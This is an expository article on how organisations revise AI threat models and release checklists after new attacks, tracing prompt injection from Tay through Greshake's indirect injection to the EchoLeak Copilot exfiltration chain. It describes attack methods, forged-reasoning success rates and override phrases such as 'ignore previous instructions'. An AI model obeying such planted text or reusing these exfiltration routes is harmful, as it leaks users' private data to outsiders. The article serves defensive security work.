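# How organisations update threat models and release checklists after new attacks on AI systems

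## Threat models and release checklists, and how they go out of date

A threat model is a written description of a system's assets, possible attackers, routes of attack and defences. A release checklist lists the checks a system must pass before launch or a major update, unless someone formally waives a check. Software companies used both long before they sold AI products, and AI developers adopted the practice. Both documents are based on what their writers knew about attacks at the time, so a new attack can make them out of date.

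Each threat in the threat model should have a defence, a test of whether that defence works, and a line in the release checklist. According to Microsoft's guide for engineers, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a threat model is unfinished until the team has created work items for each finding and for the development and testing needed to address it.

Take a recruiting assistant that scores CVs against a job description. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the assistant to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. The case comes from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of December 2025 by a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The record for that threat might look like this:

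| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | A candidate with no account hides an instruction in a CV, and the assistant recommends the candidate |
| Defence | The assistant can write a score, but only a recruiter can move a candidate to interview |
| Test | Score the same CVs with and without hidden instructions; try to trigger an interview without a recruiter |
| Checklist line | The head of security has approved the results for this version, or has accepted the remaining risk in writing |

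### The parts of a threat model

An asset is anything in the system worth protecting. Microsoft's examples include credit card data, machine learning models and their training data, and intangible things such as customer trust. A threat model describes a type of attacker by what they want, what they know and what access they start with. For the recruiting assistant, the attacker is a candidate who can upload one file. An attack vector is a route an attacker can use to reach and influence the system, and all the vectors together make up the attack surface. The book chapter *AI Threats*, from No Starch Press, illustrates this with a phone, which an attacker might reach through theft, a hostile Wi-Fi network or a malicious app.

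A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, such as from the public internet into a private network. Engineers draw a diagram of the system's data flows, often marking the boundaries with dashed lines, and look most closely at the flows that cross a boundary. Data that crosses may need validation, and a command may need a login and a permission check.

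Drawing the lines between trust zones takes judgement, and the advice for language models conflicts. A sample diagram of an AI product in a No Starch Press chapter puts the user's browser in a low-trust zone, the programming interface in a medium-trust zone, and the databases and the model in a high-trust zone, because the company controls them. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), a paper from the security firm NCC Group, instead advises designers to treat the model as a potential attacker and deny it any asset they would not give to one. Ownership is a poor guide to trust here because outsiders write part of what the model reads, even if the company runs the model on its own servers. The No Starch chapter itself lists prompt injection among the risks to the model in its trusted zone.

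Teams usually build a threat model by answering the four questions in Shostack's (2024) *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*: what the team is building, what could go wrong with it, what the team will do about that, and whether it did a good job. The answers are a diagram, a list of threats, a set of defences and a judgement on the work. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, the last question is whether the team did a "good enough" job, and the manifesto's signatories value continuous refinement over a single delivery. Under W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide*, groups writing web standards judge whether the analysis is good enough for the current stage of a specification. That version suits AI products best, because the judgement may no longer hold once the product changes. Stellar's *STRIDE template*,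 a form for blockchain developers, adds a question about whether more issues have come to light since the team wrote the model.

Many teams use STRIDE, a set of six categories, to work out what can go wrong. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created it in 1999, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The definitions below follow Microsoft's guide, and the examples apply them to the recruiting assistant.

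| Category | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claims a false identity | An outsider logs in as a recruiter |
| Tampering | Changes data without authority | A candidate alters a stored score |
| Repudiation | Acts, then denies it | A recruiter deletes an application and blames the software |
| Information disclosure | Leaks sensitive data | One candidate obtains another's CV |
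| Denial of service | Crashes or overloads the system | Someone uploads a million files |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights they should not have | A candidate triggers an action reserved for recruiters |

A team checks each element of the diagram against each category. Microsoft recommends this for novices, who might otherwise overlook whole classes of threat, but warns that it can miss design flaws that a team would find only by thinking like an attacker. For example, the effect of the hidden instruction in the CV falls under elevation of privilege, but a team would put it there only if it already knew that an AI system can follow instructions in a document.

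Microsoft tied the threat model to the launch decision in its Security Development Lifecycle, which Microsoft says became an integral part of its development process in 2004. Under the process Lipner presented that December, developers wrote threat models during design, and no covered product could ship without a Final Security Review by a team independent of its developers. That review was a release gate, a point at which a named person or body can stop a launch. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, an updated version of Lipner's paper, credits the whole process with a significantly lower rate of vulnerabilities found by outsiders, though the comparison is Microsoft's own.

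### Prompt injection and the missing boundary

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker enters it as a user of the system, and indirect when it arrives in content the model reads, such as an email, a web page or the candidate's CV. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes the two by what the attacker controls. A direct attack requires only the ability to query the model, while an indirect one requires control of a resource the model will later read, so the attacker may never use the system directly.

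Most threat models should treat jailbreaks as a separate kind of attack. NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct attack by the user to get round restrictions on what the model may output. The terminology is not settled. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of risks from a software security foundation, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined "prompt injection", insists that the two are different. Under his 2024 definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack counts as prompt injection only if an application joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, whereas a jailbreak targets the model's own safety filters.

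A threat model needs to distinguish attacks by who they harm. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and is trying to get around the developer's restrictions. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim and has only made an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary. This was the case with EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with an email. Suspending the user's account may stop a jailbreaker, but it doesn't protect against a malicious email. Good results on jailbreak tests also aren't evidence that a system is safe against indirect injection.

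Older threat models do cover attacks that turn data into commands. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the data, so the database can never interpret the data as an instruction. David C explains that language models have no equivalent fix, because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any third-party document reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model only predicts the next token.

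Developers label the parts of that sequence with tags that mark text as coming from the system's owner, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give each source a different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the model's internal activations reflect these tags. They trained a simple classifier on the activations, using identical text in different tags so that it could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they ran it on a short conversation about gardening. The classifier gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct tags, and 83% with no tags. The figure was again 85% when the whole conversation was in user tags, so the style of the text, which an attacker can choose, had overridden the tags.

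One conversation with one model, the open-weight gpt-oss-20b, would be weak evidence by itself. Ye and colleagues also attacked several models with forged text that imitated the model's private reasoning, and succeeded 61% of the time. When they reworded the forgeries to remove the imitation but keep the argument, the success rate fell to 10%. The argument alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the original forgeries worked so often.

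The boundary therefore has to go around the model, because there is nowhere to draw it inside, and the defence has to limit what the model can do once someone has misled it. David C borrows the older idea of a "confused deputy", a privileged component that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf, and calls language models inherently confusable. He cites a design rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. A recruiting assistant reading a stranger's CV could then do only what a stranger is allowed to do.

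### Four ways a threat model becomes wrong

The simplest way for a threat model to go out of date is for a new attack technique to appear while the system stays the same. Ye and colleagues asked an AI agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools, to summarise a web page that hid an instruction to upload a file of secrets to an outside server. When the instruction was written as a fake command from the user, it worked in 0 to 2% of attempts on all but one of the models. When forged reasoning was added, it worked in 56 to 70% of attempts on every model. Someone writing a threat model the day before the new technique appeared could have honestly cited the low figures, which measured resistance only to a familiar attack.

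A threat model can also become wrong when the system gains a tool or a data source. If the recruiting assistant gets permission to email candidates, a hidden instruction that could at worst have spoiled a score might now send other people's CVs to a stranger. David C equates the new impact with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tool. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, provides a check based on the same idea. Under this rule, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not operate without supervision. The recruiting assistant already has the first two, and permission to send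 email gives it the third.

Willison, in his *Prompt injection* series of posts, liked the rule but found a flaw in it. Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as safe, although an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without any private data. A Meta researcher replied that "sensitive systems" was meant to cover any system that matters, and the company changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". A team that had copied the first version into a checklist would have approved some agents as safe even though they could do harm.

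Sometimes only the underlying model changes. In the web-page test, the ordinary fake command succeeded in 26% of attempts against gpt-oss-20b but almost never against the other models, even though the task, tools and planted instruction were the same. The experiment didn't swap models in a live product, but a developer who did so, perhaps to save money, could see a similar rise in successful attacks without changing anything on the diagram. The swap could also reduce successful attacks, but in either case the earlier test results apply only to the old model.

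Finally, a threat model entry can be wrong without any new attack, because it may rest on an assumption that was false from the start. David C reports that many security professionals with a background in web applications think prompt injection is similar to SQL injection. A team that believes this will look for an equivalent of the parameterised query, install a product marketed as stopping injections, and mark the threat as closed. Microsoft advises teams to write down such assumptions and consider what happens if they fail. One of its examples is that all authenticated users have benign intent. Even if that were true, it would do little to protect the recruiting assistant, because the hostile text comes from someone who never logged in.

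A company knows when it adds a tool or replaces a model, so it can review its threat model before anyone attacks. It usually learns about new attack techniques and false assumptions because somebody attacks the system, with or without permission. A team that revisits its checklist only when the product changes will therefore miss them.

### The update cycle

The response to a new attack has seven steps: observe, reproduce, generalise, revise the threat model, add a defence and a test, decide whether to release, and monitor. Few organisations will follow them so neatly, and an urgent fix may well come before anyone understands the attack.

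A new attack may come to light through a researcher's report, a customer's complaint or an odd entry in a log. The organisation then has to reproduce it on its own system, with that system's tools and permissions, because an attack that works on one product may fail on another. This is a form of red teaming, which means attacking one's own system, by hand or automatically, to find its weaknesses.

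The threat model entry should cover the whole class of attack, which a quick fix can easily miss. Here, the class is any text from a candidate, in any file, that changes what the assistant does. If the hidden text in the CV said "ignore previous instructions", blocking that phrase would not be enough. David C warns against this approach because an attacker can rephrase the instruction in endless ways. Microsoft's format for a well-written threat helps because it requires the attacker, the preconditions, the action and the consequences, none of which depends on the exact wording of the attack. Revising the model also means looking for other places where the same preconditions hold, such as cover letters or linked portfolios.

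The team then adds a defence and keeps the original attack as a regression test, which checks whether a fixed weakness has returned. This test is useful but proves fairly little, because the next attacker may not repeat the same attack. An adaptive attack, which is designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence, is a harder test.

Both kinds of test produce an attack success rate, which is hard to interpret without knowing what it measures. It may be the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds at least once. If each attempt has a 2% chance and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can make 100 of them has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^100). Even if none of 100 independent attempts succeeds, the result is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 3%. More generally, according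 to Infosecurity Magazine, AI systems allow only statistical assurances, whereas older software allowed definite ones. A checklist line that reads "prompt injection: tested" omits the success rate, what it measures and how many attempts were made.

A launch can then proceed only if someone accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the defences are in place. Stellar's template lets the business document a risk and accept it instead of mitigating it. OpenAI did something similar in public in October 2025, around the launch of its Atlas browser. Its head of security, whom Willison quotes, called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem" and recommended a mode without access to the user's accounts when a task did not need them. According to David C, a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use of a language model. For a product already on the market,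 the decision is whether to leave the affected feature running while engineers work on the fix.

Monitoring is the last step and supplies the next observation. Attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, so failed tool calls can reveal them early if the developer logs those calls and someone reads the logs.

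## 2016–2024: How prompt injection entered threat models

### Tay and the attack Microsoft had not planned for

On Wednesday 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. The company took it offline within a day because it was posting racist and sexist tweets. Microsoft apologised that Friday, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*.

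Users had attacked Microsoft's chatbot Tay in two ways. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human-like chatbot* (2016) describes the simpler one, in which a user tweeted "repeat after me" and Tay posted the message that came with it. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, describes a slower attack in its *Case Studies Page*. Tay used its conversations as training data, so users who coordinated to send it abuse taught it to write abuse itself. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the account at first repeated what it was sent and later generated its own offensive tweets.

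A threat model should treat Tay's parroting and its poisoning as separate threats, because they need different defences. Microsoft had to limit what Tay would repeat to stop the parroting, and control what it learned from to stop the poisoning. MITRE's catalogue entry covers only the poisoning. It leaves out the parroting, in which a stranger typed an instruction and the bot obeyed, although this looks much more like prompt injection.

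In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, wrote that the team had built filters into Tay, run user studies and stress-tested the bot before launch. He said the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" for this attack. Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent. This was a release condition of sorts, but he named no test for whether Microsoft had met it.

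Microsoft accidentally re-released Tay five days later, on 30 March, while testing it, and the bot posted drug-related tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter reports that engineers had by then stopped the racist and sexist remarks. Blocking the outputs that had already embarrassed the company did not prevent a different embarrassing output. Microsoft also needed a technical block, rather than a promise in a blog post, to keep a test version off a public account.

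### Microsoft's 2019 guidance

Microsoft published threat modelling guidance for machine learning in November 2019, more than three and a half years after Tay. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) don't name the chatbot in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, but several of their security review questions fit it closely. They ask what trolling would look like for the product, whether the team trains on text from users, and whether the team could restore an earlier version of the model if someone contaminated the data.

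Marshall and colleagues moved the trust boundary by telling reviewers to assume that an attacker had compromised both the training data and its supplier, whereas reviewers of ordinary software could treat a company's own database as fairly safe. They called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, and listed eleven threats, most with defences, a severity rating and the nearest equivalent in traditional software. In a companion guide, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) described nine threats for staff who had to triage reports of AI flaws. The two documents gave Microsoft's reviewers and incident staff a common vocabulary for attacks on models, but neither set a minimum standard that a product had to meet before launch.

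The guidance anticipates the update cycle in one line, where Marshall and colleagues tell teams to collect news stories about attacks on similar products and ask what the same attack would do to their own. They also call their documents "living", which can make it hard to know which version a team has used. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020) welcomed the guidance and asked authors to name and version such models so that people could discuss them precisely.

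None of the eleven threats is an instruction hidden in data, though two come close. One is adversarial perturbation, in which an attacker alters an input to get the answer they want. For the recruiting assistant, this would include a CV doctored to receive a higher score. But the entry describes the damage mainly as wrong classifications, so it gives a reviewer little reason to ask whether the CV could make the assistant send an email.

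The entry on "neural net reprogramming" comes closer still. It describes a crafted query that makes a system do a task its creator never intended, which is a fair description of prompt injection. However, its example is an outsider who uses a facial recognition service to build a harmful app, and its defences are stronger logins and closing the offender's account. These defences only work against attackers who use the service themselves, so they don't help against a job candidate whose CV a recruiter uploads in good faith.

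### What 28 organisations feared in 2020

In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and their Microsoft colleagues found that few organisations were ready for even the attacks on Microsoft's list. They interviewed staff at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each one, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who in some small organisations were the same person.

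All 28 organisations said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business. Only three said they secured those systems, 22 said they did not, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. According to the paper's introduction, 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools, a figure that seems to count the three unsatisfactory answers as "no". Five organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

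The interviewers then read out a list of attacks and asked which would hurt the organisation most.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Organisations choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Corrupts the training data | 10 |
| Model stealing | Copies a model by querying it | 6 |
| Model inversion | Recovers private training data from the model | 4 |
| Backdoored model | Plants a hidden flaw during outsourced training | 4 |
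| Membership inference | Finds out whether a person's record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | Alters an input so that the model misjudges it | 2 |
| Reprogramming | Turns the model to a task its creator did not intend | 0 |

Four other attacks also received no votes. The votes add up to 29, which is more than the number of organisations, although each could choose only one attack, so the figures contain a small error. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning may have received the most votes because people remembered Tay, and one financial technology firm did cite it. Tay was the incident most likely to make companies worry about chatbots, but it made some of them worry about training data instead.

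The vote cannot show whether anyone feared hidden instructions, because they were not on the list. The list also matched the eleven threats in Microsoft's guidance, but Kumar and Marshall had worked on both documents, so the match is weak evidence that the list was complete.

The finding that few organisations were prepared is more convincing. Most of the sample came from security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care, and all the organisations had relatively mature investments in machine learning, so less specialised companies were probably no better prepared. The study left out start-ups and drew mostly on organisations in the United States and Europe. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites similar results from Boenisch and colleagues, who interviewed 72 participants and found that awareness of security threats was low because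 functionality took priority.

Many security analysts in Kumar and colleagues' study assumed that popular machine learning toolkits had already been tested for security, since large companies had released them. One organisation that rented its models said it expected the provider to make them robust. Organisations like these were unlikely to discover a new class of attack themselves, so they depended on someone else to document it.

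### The matrix that became ATLAS

Kumar and colleagues had asked for a searchable catalogue in which researchers would register new attacks. They wanted it to extend ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of what attackers do against ordinary computer networks, because security analysts already used ATT&CK every day. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced the result, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, on 22 October. Microsoft and MITRE had built it with contributions from 11 other organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch.

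The matrix arranged attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage) and technique (how they do it). An analyst could now follow an attack from start to finish, including the steps that didn't involve AI. In one of MITRE's case studies, a Microsoft red team used a valid account to find a model file and its training data, a step that a threat model covering only the model would have missed. The team then worked out in private which inputs would fool the model and replayed them against the live service.

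MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* acknowledged that it prescribed no definitive defences and did not rank the risks, so teams could not turn it directly into a release checklist. They could only use it to look for threats they had overlooked.

In spring 2021 a larger group released version 2.0 and, according to MITRE, renamed the matrix ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). The ATLAS website opened that June with 16 tactics, 30 techniques and 13 case studies. Fourteen of the 16 tactics came from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021), so most of the structure was still based on attacks on conventional networks.

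### Why hidden instructions were missing

An early version of MITRE's case studies describes eleven incidents, none of which involves an instruction hidden in data. The incidents include attackers evading spam filters and malware detectors, fooling face recognition systems, and copying models. The case studies classify the incident with Microsoft's chatbot Tay as poisoning.

Most of the products in these cases had no instructions to override. A spam filter, for example, takes an email and returns a score. An attacker can write an email that gets the wrong score, but including "forward this message to my address" won't make the filter forward it, because the filter can't send email and wasn't built to follow instructions. Training data and inputs that cause mistakes were therefore the right focus for such systems.

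This began to change in June 2020, when OpenAI offered developers access to GPT-3, a language model they could direct in plain English. A developer wrote an instruction such as "translate this into French", attached the user's text and sent both to the model with no boundary between them. The matrix came out only four months later, when few companies had such products on the market.

MITRE also asked contributors to the matrix for attacks on production, commercial systems. This was a sensible way to keep out attacks that had worked only in a laboratory, and it meant analysts could trust that every attack listed had worked on a real system. But it also excluded attacks on a new kind of product until someone was selling that product, which would have delayed the addition of prompt injection.

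It would be unfair to blame the documents of 2019 and 2020 for leaving out an attack on software that barely existed. But the reprogramming entry already had a suitable definition and limited it to one kind of attacker. If it had also covered others who could put text in front of the model, it might still have applied after GPT-3 was released.

### From a private report to a public name

The first known report of prompt injection was private. Preamble, an American AI security company, says it told OpenAI on 3 May 2022 that a user could make GPT-3 ignore its developer's instructions. Preamble called the flaw command injection, and published its account of the disclosure only after others had made the problem public that September.

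Companies keep a vulnerability secret to give the vendor time to fix it before attackers learn about it. Here the secrecy achieved little, because the attack still worked on GPT-3 four months later. Meanwhile, other developers were building products on the same model and could not have known about the report.

Around 12 September 2022, the data scientist Riley Goodside posted the examples that made prompt injection widely known. He asked GPT-3 to translate a text from English into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore those directions and output "Haha pwned!!" instead, and the model did. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could reproduce this in a minute.

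Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" on 12 September, by analogy with SQL injection. The name helped security staff recognise the attack as an application vulnerability and categorise it. It also led people to mistakenly compare it with SQL injection, which David C was still correcting in 2025. Four days after naming the attack, Willison published a post saying that he did not know how to solve it.

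Within the same week, Twitter users used the technique against a live product. The job site Remoteli.io ran a GPT-3 bot that replied to tweets about remote work, and users told it to ignore its instructions and say absurd things, including that it was responsible for the Challenger disaster. The episode resembled "repeat after me", but this bot had no built-in function for repeating things and followed users' instructions for the same reason it followed its owner's.

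In November 2022 Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro, in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, tested the attack more systematically on short GPT-3 applications. They separated "goal hijacking", which makes the model do something else, from "prompt leaking", which makes it reveal the developer's instructions, and found leaking harder. Both were direct attacks, in which the attacker was the person typing, and the worst outcome was usually an embarrassed company or a leaked prompt. A cautious product team could reasonably have rated the threat as minor if its product only wrote text.

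### Greshake and the attacker who never logs in

That rating became indefensible on 23 February 2023, when Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues released the paper now titled *Not what you've signed up for*. It introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the user is the victim. The remedy in Microsoft's 2019 entry on reprogramming was to close the user's account, which would only punish the victim of this new attack.

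The February version of the paper tested attacks on applications that the researchers had built themselves. These gave a language model the kind of tools that companies were starting to add to their products, such as web search, email, an address book and a memory that lasted between sessions. The researchers placed instructions in the content these tools would fetch. The May version added attacks on code-completion tools and on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which by then ran on GPT-4.

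The attacks went well beyond silly output:

- **Data theft.** Hidden text on a web page made Bing Chat try to coax the user's real name out of them and pass it on through a link.
- **Spreading.** An email told the assistant to send the same email to everyone in the address book, whose assistants could then do the same.
- **Remote control.** An injected instruction made the model fetch further instructions from the attacker's server.
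- **Persistence.** The model saved the injection to its memory, so that it took effect again in a later session.

The researchers tested the attacks on Bing Chat using their own web pages, which the chatbot read through the Edge browser, so they exposed no members of the public to the attacks. The paper gives worked examples but no attack success rates, so it shows that the attacks were possible but not how often they would succeed. It also doesn't show that any criminal was using them.

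The first of these was enough to require a new entry in a threat model. The paper identified an attacker (anyone who can publish a page or send an email), a route (whatever the model retrieves) and consequences that depended on the product's tools. It also moved the trust boundary again. In 2019 Microsoft had told reviewers to distrust the data a model learns from. Now they also had to distrust everything it read while working. Many later papers also studied indirect injection. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 37 attack papers up to October 2025, of which 20 dealt with indirect injection and 17 with direct.

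### The first official entries

On 1 August 2023, OWASP published version 1.0 of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which ranked prompt injection first. The project had started only that May. Its contributors wrote up 43 possible threats and reduced them to ten through rounds of voting, so the ranking was based on expert opinion rather than a count of incidents.

The entry covered direct and indirect injection, and one of its examples was a CV with hidden text praising the candidate. It advised developers to limit the model's privileges, require a person's approval for sensitive actions, keep outside content separate from the user's prompt, and treat the model as an untrusted user. A team could copy most of these into a release checklist. For instance, a tester can check that "the assistant cannot email anyone without a recruiter's approval", but not that "the assistant resists prompt injection".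 The list gave no method for measuring how well a defence worked.

It also called direct injection "jailbreaking". *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers still often used the two terms interchangeably.

On 30 August, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning about building products on language models. One example was a bank chatbot that can see a customer's transactions. An attacker sends the customer a payment request with an instruction in the reference field. When the customer asks the chatbot about their spending, it reads the instruction and sends money to the attacker. The NCSC compared the technology to software still in beta testing and suggested that a bank might not let such a chatbot make transactions for customers at all. A company could apply this advice at release by launching the chatbot without the feature that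 would let an attacker take money.

MITRE (2023) announced on 6 November that ATLAS had added attacks on language models, with case studies from that year. In one, a malicious website could take over a ChatGPT session when a plugin read the page, and steal the conversation history. In another, someone used prompt injection on MathGPT, a site that answered mathematics questions with GPT-3, to get the site's API key, which was billed for its use of the model. Both examples came from working products, as the catalogue's early rule required, so an analyst could show them to a manager who thought the threat was theoretical.

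NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, AI 100-2, first covered generative AI in the edition published in January 2024. That edition kept evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks as the main classes for predictive systems such as spam filters, and gave generative systems their own branch with sections on direct and indirect prompt injection. It described several defences and warned that none offered full protection.

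Building on that warning, the March 2025 edition suggested that developers design systems on the assumption that injection will succeed if the model reads untrusted content, for example by giving separate models different permissions. A release check based on that assumption has to cover what a misled model could do as well as how often testers can mislead it. The edition also classified jailbreaks and other attacks by the user as direct prompting, separate from indirect prompt injection.

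### How long the entries took

The table counts the days from two starting points, because direct and indirect injection became public at different times.

| Date | Event | Days after the attack got its name | Days after the paper on indirect injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2022 | Preamble reports the flaw privately to OpenAI | 132 days before | – |
| 12 September 2022 | Public demonstration and naming | 0 | – |
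| 23 February 2023 | Greshake and colleagues demonstrate indirect injection | 164 | 0 |
| 1 August 2023 | First listing, in the OWASP Top 10 | 323 | 159 |
| 30 August 2023 | First detailed official guidance, from the NCSC | 352 | 188 |
| 6 November 2023 | MITRE announces the ATLAS update | 420 | 256 |
| 4 January 2024 | NIST taxonomy | 479 | 315 |

Prompt injection took between ten and eleven months to go from a public demonstration to a widely used list, and almost sixteen to reach NIST. Indirect injection, the more dangerous form, took about five months to reach the list and about ten to reach NIST. By comparison, more than three and a half years passed between Tay and Microsoft's published guidance, though the company may have changed its internal practice much sooner.

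These delays were arguably reasonable. In September 2022 the attack made chatbots say foolish things, and a catalogue that included every such output would soon have been useless to an analyst with limited time. The harm depended on products that could read outside content and act on it, and Microsoft did not launch Bing Chat until February 2023. A standards body also has to settle definitions that others will use for years. NIST's 2025 edition rearranged the previous edition's categories, which suggests that an earlier taxonomy would have needed even more revision.

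Caution explains only part of the delay. OWASP first listed prompt injection about three months after starting its project, so for most of the delay nobody there was working on a list. The evidence was also unusually easy to gather. It didn't take a large study to show that GPT-3 would follow an instruction in the text it was translating, and by the end of the first week the Remoteli.io case had shown that the attack worked on a live product. How much harm it could do was still uncertain, but a provisional entry could have included that caveat.

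On 13 September 2022, a product team could with little effort have written in its threat model that anyone who supplies text to the model may be able to control it, that no reliable fix was known, and that the model should therefore not have access to anything that person should not reach. A team that did this would have been ready for indirect injection five months before the paper on it appeared. The advice would have been sound even if the attack had turned out to be rare, since limiting privileges is ordinary good practice.

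The delay probably mattered most to companies like those Kumar and colleagues interviewed, which waited to learn from vendors and published guidance what to defend against. Specialists could read Willison's posts and Greshake's paper. Vendors added new features before the lists came out. OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, four weeks after Greshake and colleagues had described the danger and more than four months before OWASP's first list. The conversation history in the ATLAS case study was stolen through one of those plugins.

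## 2025: From the EchoLeak attack to revised release checks

By 2025 prompt injection was on all the main lists of AI threats, and Microsoft had already written about the version that arrives by email. In a post about Spotlighting, a 2024 technique for marking outside text so that a model can tell it from instructions, Microsoft described a malicious email that makes an AI system search the user's mailbox for subjects such as "Password Reset" and leak what it finds by fetching an image from the attacker's server. In January 2025 researchers did much the same to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's office assistant, and named the flaw EchoLeak. Enough is public about it to follow the attack from its discovery to a threat model entry and a set of release checks.

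### Discovery, repair and severity

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on published material, dates the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, an identifier reserved on 9 April according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025).

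The attack could therefore have worked on customers for up to four months after Microsoft learned of it. Ravia (2025), who headed the research, wrote in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that no known administrator setting or user behaviour would have prevented it, and that Microsoft had confirmed no customers were affected. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none" three days after the flaw became public. Microsoft runs the service, so it is well placed to know whether customers were affected, but outsiders can't check.

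Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical) on CVSS, the standard severity scale. NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, scored it 7.5 (high). Both judged that an attacker could reach Copilot over the network with no account and no action by the user, and that the loss of confidentiality would be high. Unlike NIST, Microsoft also judged that the attacker could alter data slightly and that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component. The disagreement about spread amounts to one about whether the attack crossed a trust boundary, which is hard to settle for an assistant designed to bring together material from many places.

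Nobody is known to have stolen data with EchoLeak, and researchers had demonstrated similar leaks before. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate it when they call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. On the day of disclosure, Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. One of those earlier attacks was also on Copilot. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a researcher found in February 2024 that a phishing email could make Copilot collect sensitive messages and hide them in a link, and Microsoft fixed this in July.

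Unlike the earlier attack, EchoLeak did not require the user to click a link. The user still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the attacker's email, but asking questions that draw on email is a normal use of Copilot.

### How an email became a leak

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches their mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, then gives the model the most relevant results together with the question. With this design, called retrieval-augmented generation, the model's context (all the text it receives for one answer) can contain material from many authors.

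The attack began when someone outside the company sent an employee an email. Microsoft had a classifier to catch emails containing instructions for the model, but it missed this one. Ravia argues that such emails are inherently difficult to detect, because instructions to an assistant can look just like instructions to the employee. The email sat in the mailbox until the employee asked the assistant a question to which it seemed relevant.

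At that point the model received the outsider's email alongside the company's private data. The email contained instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in the model's context, which could include the earlier conversation, retrieved files and messages, and the names of the user and the organisation.

Copilot could not email the stolen data to the attacker by itself, so the attack made it write an answer that included a web address containing the data. The software displaying the answer treated the address as the location of a picture and requested it automatically, which delivered the data to the attacker. Microsoft had two controls at this stage. A filter removed outside links from answers, but it did not recognise every kind of link. A browser rule allowed pictures only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft service that would fetch material from other sites.

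The EchoLeak attack got past three controls. Two of them did not involve language models, and a conventional security review could have found their gaps.

### Writing the threat entry

Aim Labs carried out the observation step of the seven-step update cycle. The researchers disclosed more than one attack chain, so Microsoft had several to reproduce. One required the user to click a link, and another required them to accept an invitation to a website. A team that reproduced only the version without a click might have left the others open.

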